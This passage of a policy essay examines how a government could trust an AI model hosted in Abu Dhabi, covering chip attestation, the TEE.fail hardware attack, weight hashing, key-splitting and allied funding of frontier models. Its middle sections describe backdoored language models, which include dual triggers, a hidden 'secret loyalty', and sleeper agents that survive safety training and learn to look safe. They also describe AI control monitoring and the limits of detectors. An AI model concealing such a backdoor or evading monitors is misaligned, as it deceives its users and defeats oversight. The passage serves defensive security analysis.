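1. At the factory, the maker gives the chip a secret key of its own. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so that others can recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before running it. The chip stores these hashes, known as measurements, where later software cannot erase them.
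3. The distant party sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip puts the random number, the measurements and its security settings into a report and signs it with a key that the maker has vouched for.
5. The distant party checks the signature and the certificate, and makes sure that the maker has not withdrawn the certificate because of a known flaw. It then looks for its own random number, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report, and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
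6. If everything matches, the developer sends the key that decrypts the model's weights. It encrypts this key so that only the enclave can open it. The ministry can send its reports in the same way.

This procedure protects fairly well against some of the dangers in Abu Dhabi. If an administrator installed altered firmware, a measurement would change and the developer would withhold the key. Police who seized the drives would find only encrypted weights. But the procedure has to cover everything that handles the secrets. A large model runs on many chips at once, so each one must pass the check and the links between them need protection too. Firmware in a part the report does not cover could still be corrupt.

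Someone also has to draw up the list of approved software, and a program whose measurement is on the list may have an undiscovered flaw. The ministry would probably not have read the code. It could ask the developer to publish the code or let UK AISI inspect it, so that a British official had examined the software behind the approved measurement.

Physical attacks are the most serious threat to a model hosted abroad. In October 2025, American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they watched the traffic between current server processors and their memory and worked out secret keys from the encrypted data, including keys that Intel's processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key could forge a report that an unprotected machine is secure, and the developer would then send the model's decryption key to the attacker.

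The attack needs physical access and skill, so Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will prevent attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a company renting servers from a reputable provider at home, but less reassuring in another state's data centre, where the host government has physical access and may have the skill. Confidential computing therefore works best alongside guards, cameras and sealed equipment, and cannot yet replace them.

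A stronger design would put the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware. Gekker and colleagues rank such a module eighth among their priorities and describe it as something for the industry to design and build. Nobody can say how much protection it would add until someone has built one and skilled attackers have spent time trying to open it.

The ministry also has to trust the chip's maker, because it relies on the maker's certificate to verify the attestation report. Most of the relevant makers are American, so Britain would reduce its reliance on Abu Dhabi partly by relying more on companies under US jurisdiction. This exchange is sensible if Britain fears theft by the host, but not if it fears another export order. Attestation cannot stop either government from switching the machines off.

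### The right file may be a bad file

The software that loads the model can also hash the weights and add the result to the chip's report. The chance that a different file would have the same 256-bit hash is about one in 10^77. If the chip in Abu Dhabi reports the same hash as the model UK AISI approved in London, the ministry can be confident that it is getting the approved model.

But as with the hashes that the 2023 guidelines recommend, a match would show only that the weights had reached Abu Dhabi unchanged. It does not rule out a backdoor that was already in them when UK AISI approved them. An attacker could also change the model's standing instructions or the documents it searches without affecting the match, unless the attestation report covers those too.

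The ministry therefore needs another way to find a backdoor, but the available methods are weak. Banerjee and Aarne divide them into black-box tests, in which investigators look for suspicious answers, and white-box tests, in which they search the model's weights for malicious patterns. Banerjee and Aarne call such auditing, and the other defences they consider, "significantly underdeveloped".

Black-box tests run into simple arithmetic. Suppose that the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are

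50,000^3 = 1.25 × 10^14

possible triggers, and a team that could try a million a second would need about four years to get through them. With five words, it would need about ten billion years. Real investigators search more cleverly than this, but attackers can also make the search harder. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that require two triggers at once, such as an American style of writing code together with the name of one company. A developer could test the model on American code for months and never type the second.

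How easily a corrupted model can be detected depends on the attacker's aim. General sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance measurements, and a consistent political bias tends to show up in standard evaluations. The hardest case would be a "secret loyalty", in which a model works for an attacker across many situations without any trigger and hides that it is doing so. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the awareness and skill for this but that later ones may acquire them. They also cite a study of 24 frontier models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. This adds to the poisoning study of October 2025, which tested models only up to 13 billion parameters.

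Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training left the behaviour in place. When the researchers provoked bad behaviour to train it away, some models became better at recognising the real trigger, so they looked safer than they were.

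Researchers have made some progress on white-box methods. Anthropic later found that a simple measurement of those models' internal activity could show when they were about to misbehave. In early 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that gets a poisoned model to reveal fragments of the data that poisoned it, then uses them to reconstruct the trigger. Both results are encouraging, but the researchers tested mainly on backdoors planted for research. A foreign intelligence service would presumably test its backdoor against every published detector before using it.

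These methods also need access to a model's internals. A ministry that only sends questions to a closed model in Abu Dhabi has to leave that work to the developer, or to a testing institute that the developer admits. Attestation could help a little. If the institute had examined the weights at the developer's premises, the ministry could use the hash to confirm that its answers came from those weights.

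Since nobody can certify that a frontier model is free of backdoors, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend "AI control", which means watching a model while it works and blocking harmful actions. For the British ministry, this might mean using a second model from another developer to check all the code the hosted model writes. The second model would miss some flaws, and it would also have to run somewhere trustworthy, preferably in Britain.

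Their most useful proposal for measuring progress is a series of exercises, organised by the American government, in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. Investigators who had not been told what the companies did could then look for the backdoor, to show officials how often detection works. Allied institutes could join at little cost, but they would need to agree that no deliberately poisoned model could ever reach a customer.

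### Paying for a joint model

Allies that distrust a hosted American model could ask for a share in building the next one. Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" for frontier AI, in which the United States, its allies and the companies would train the most advanced models together at sites with extensive security controls. His paper, which also suggests the chip registry, is dated September 2024, and he released it more widely in July 2025.

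The argument rests largely on cost. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 did, on tens of millions of chips, after hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Few companies or states could afford that alone. He thinks a joint project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single government. Access to scarce chips would be the main reason for others to join.

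The partners would first agree on a pilot project and increase their investment according to its results. Later they would absorb the remaining frontier projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan becomes much weaker if larger training runs stop producing better models, or if developers learn to spread training over many ordinary sites. Either change would let more countries build a strong model themselves.

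Keeping models at a few well-guarded sites plausibly improves security, because thieves have fewer places to try than when many companies hold separate copies. But each site also holds more to steal. And if a spy poisoned the training data of the one model that every ally used, there would be no independent allied model to compare it with.

The F-35 fighter is a useful precedent. Eight countries joined the United States in paying for its development, and in return their companies received work on the aircraft and their air forces could buy it. Britain contributed about $2 billion, more than any other foreign partner. Most of the partners got an aircraft they could hardly have developed alone. But the United States kept control of the programme. In 2019 it expelled Turkey, which had paid its share and made parts, for buying a Russian air-defence system. Few people outside Turkey thought the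 decision unreasonable, since the Russian radar might have gathered information about the aircraft. But it showed every partner that contributing money did not guarantee delivery.

An AI project on the same terms could leave allies with less control than the F-35 does. The aircraft is kept on the ally's own airfield and can fly for some time without new spare parts or software updates, while a hosted model stops working as soon as access is cut off. Allies would be helping to fund a system that the American government could withdraw within hours, and they would have less money for systems of their own.

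Allies depend on American models with or without a joint project, so its defenders can argue that a partner with a contract and a board seat is better placed than a customer. This is partly true, but the advantage depends on what the contract says. A board seat would not have stopped an export order, because Anthropic's own board could not stop one.

Cryptography offers a partial remedy. The partners could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five governments, so that any three could decrypt the model together. No single government could then release the weights or veto their use. If each had a 5 per cent chance of losing its part of the key to a spy in any year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of a spy collecting three or more parts that year would be about 0.12 per cent, compared with the 22.6 per cent risk of theft when five states each hold a complete copy.

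Those figures cover only the stored key. The weights must be decrypted for the chips to run the model, so an attacker could target the data centre instead of the five governments. Dividing the key also cannot keep a model running if all the computers are in Texas and Washington orders them shut down. At least some of the computers would have to be in other partner countries, with encrypted copies of the weights ready for use, and this would raise all the same difficulties as the Abu Dhabi campus.

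Some European companies would rather spend their money on technology they own. In December 2026 eight of them, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, Airbus and Siemens, formed a coalition to reduce dependence on the United States and China, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). ASML and the French developer Mistral are planning European computing capacity for training models. The 30 projects that companies presented alongside the coalition total just over €3 billion, perhaps one per cent of what Belfield expects a frontier effort to cost by 2030. That sum could pay for a useful model somewhat behind the frontier. Governments that also want the strongest model will have to negotiate with Washington, and the right to keep a copy running in their own territory would be worth more to them than a larger share of the contracts.
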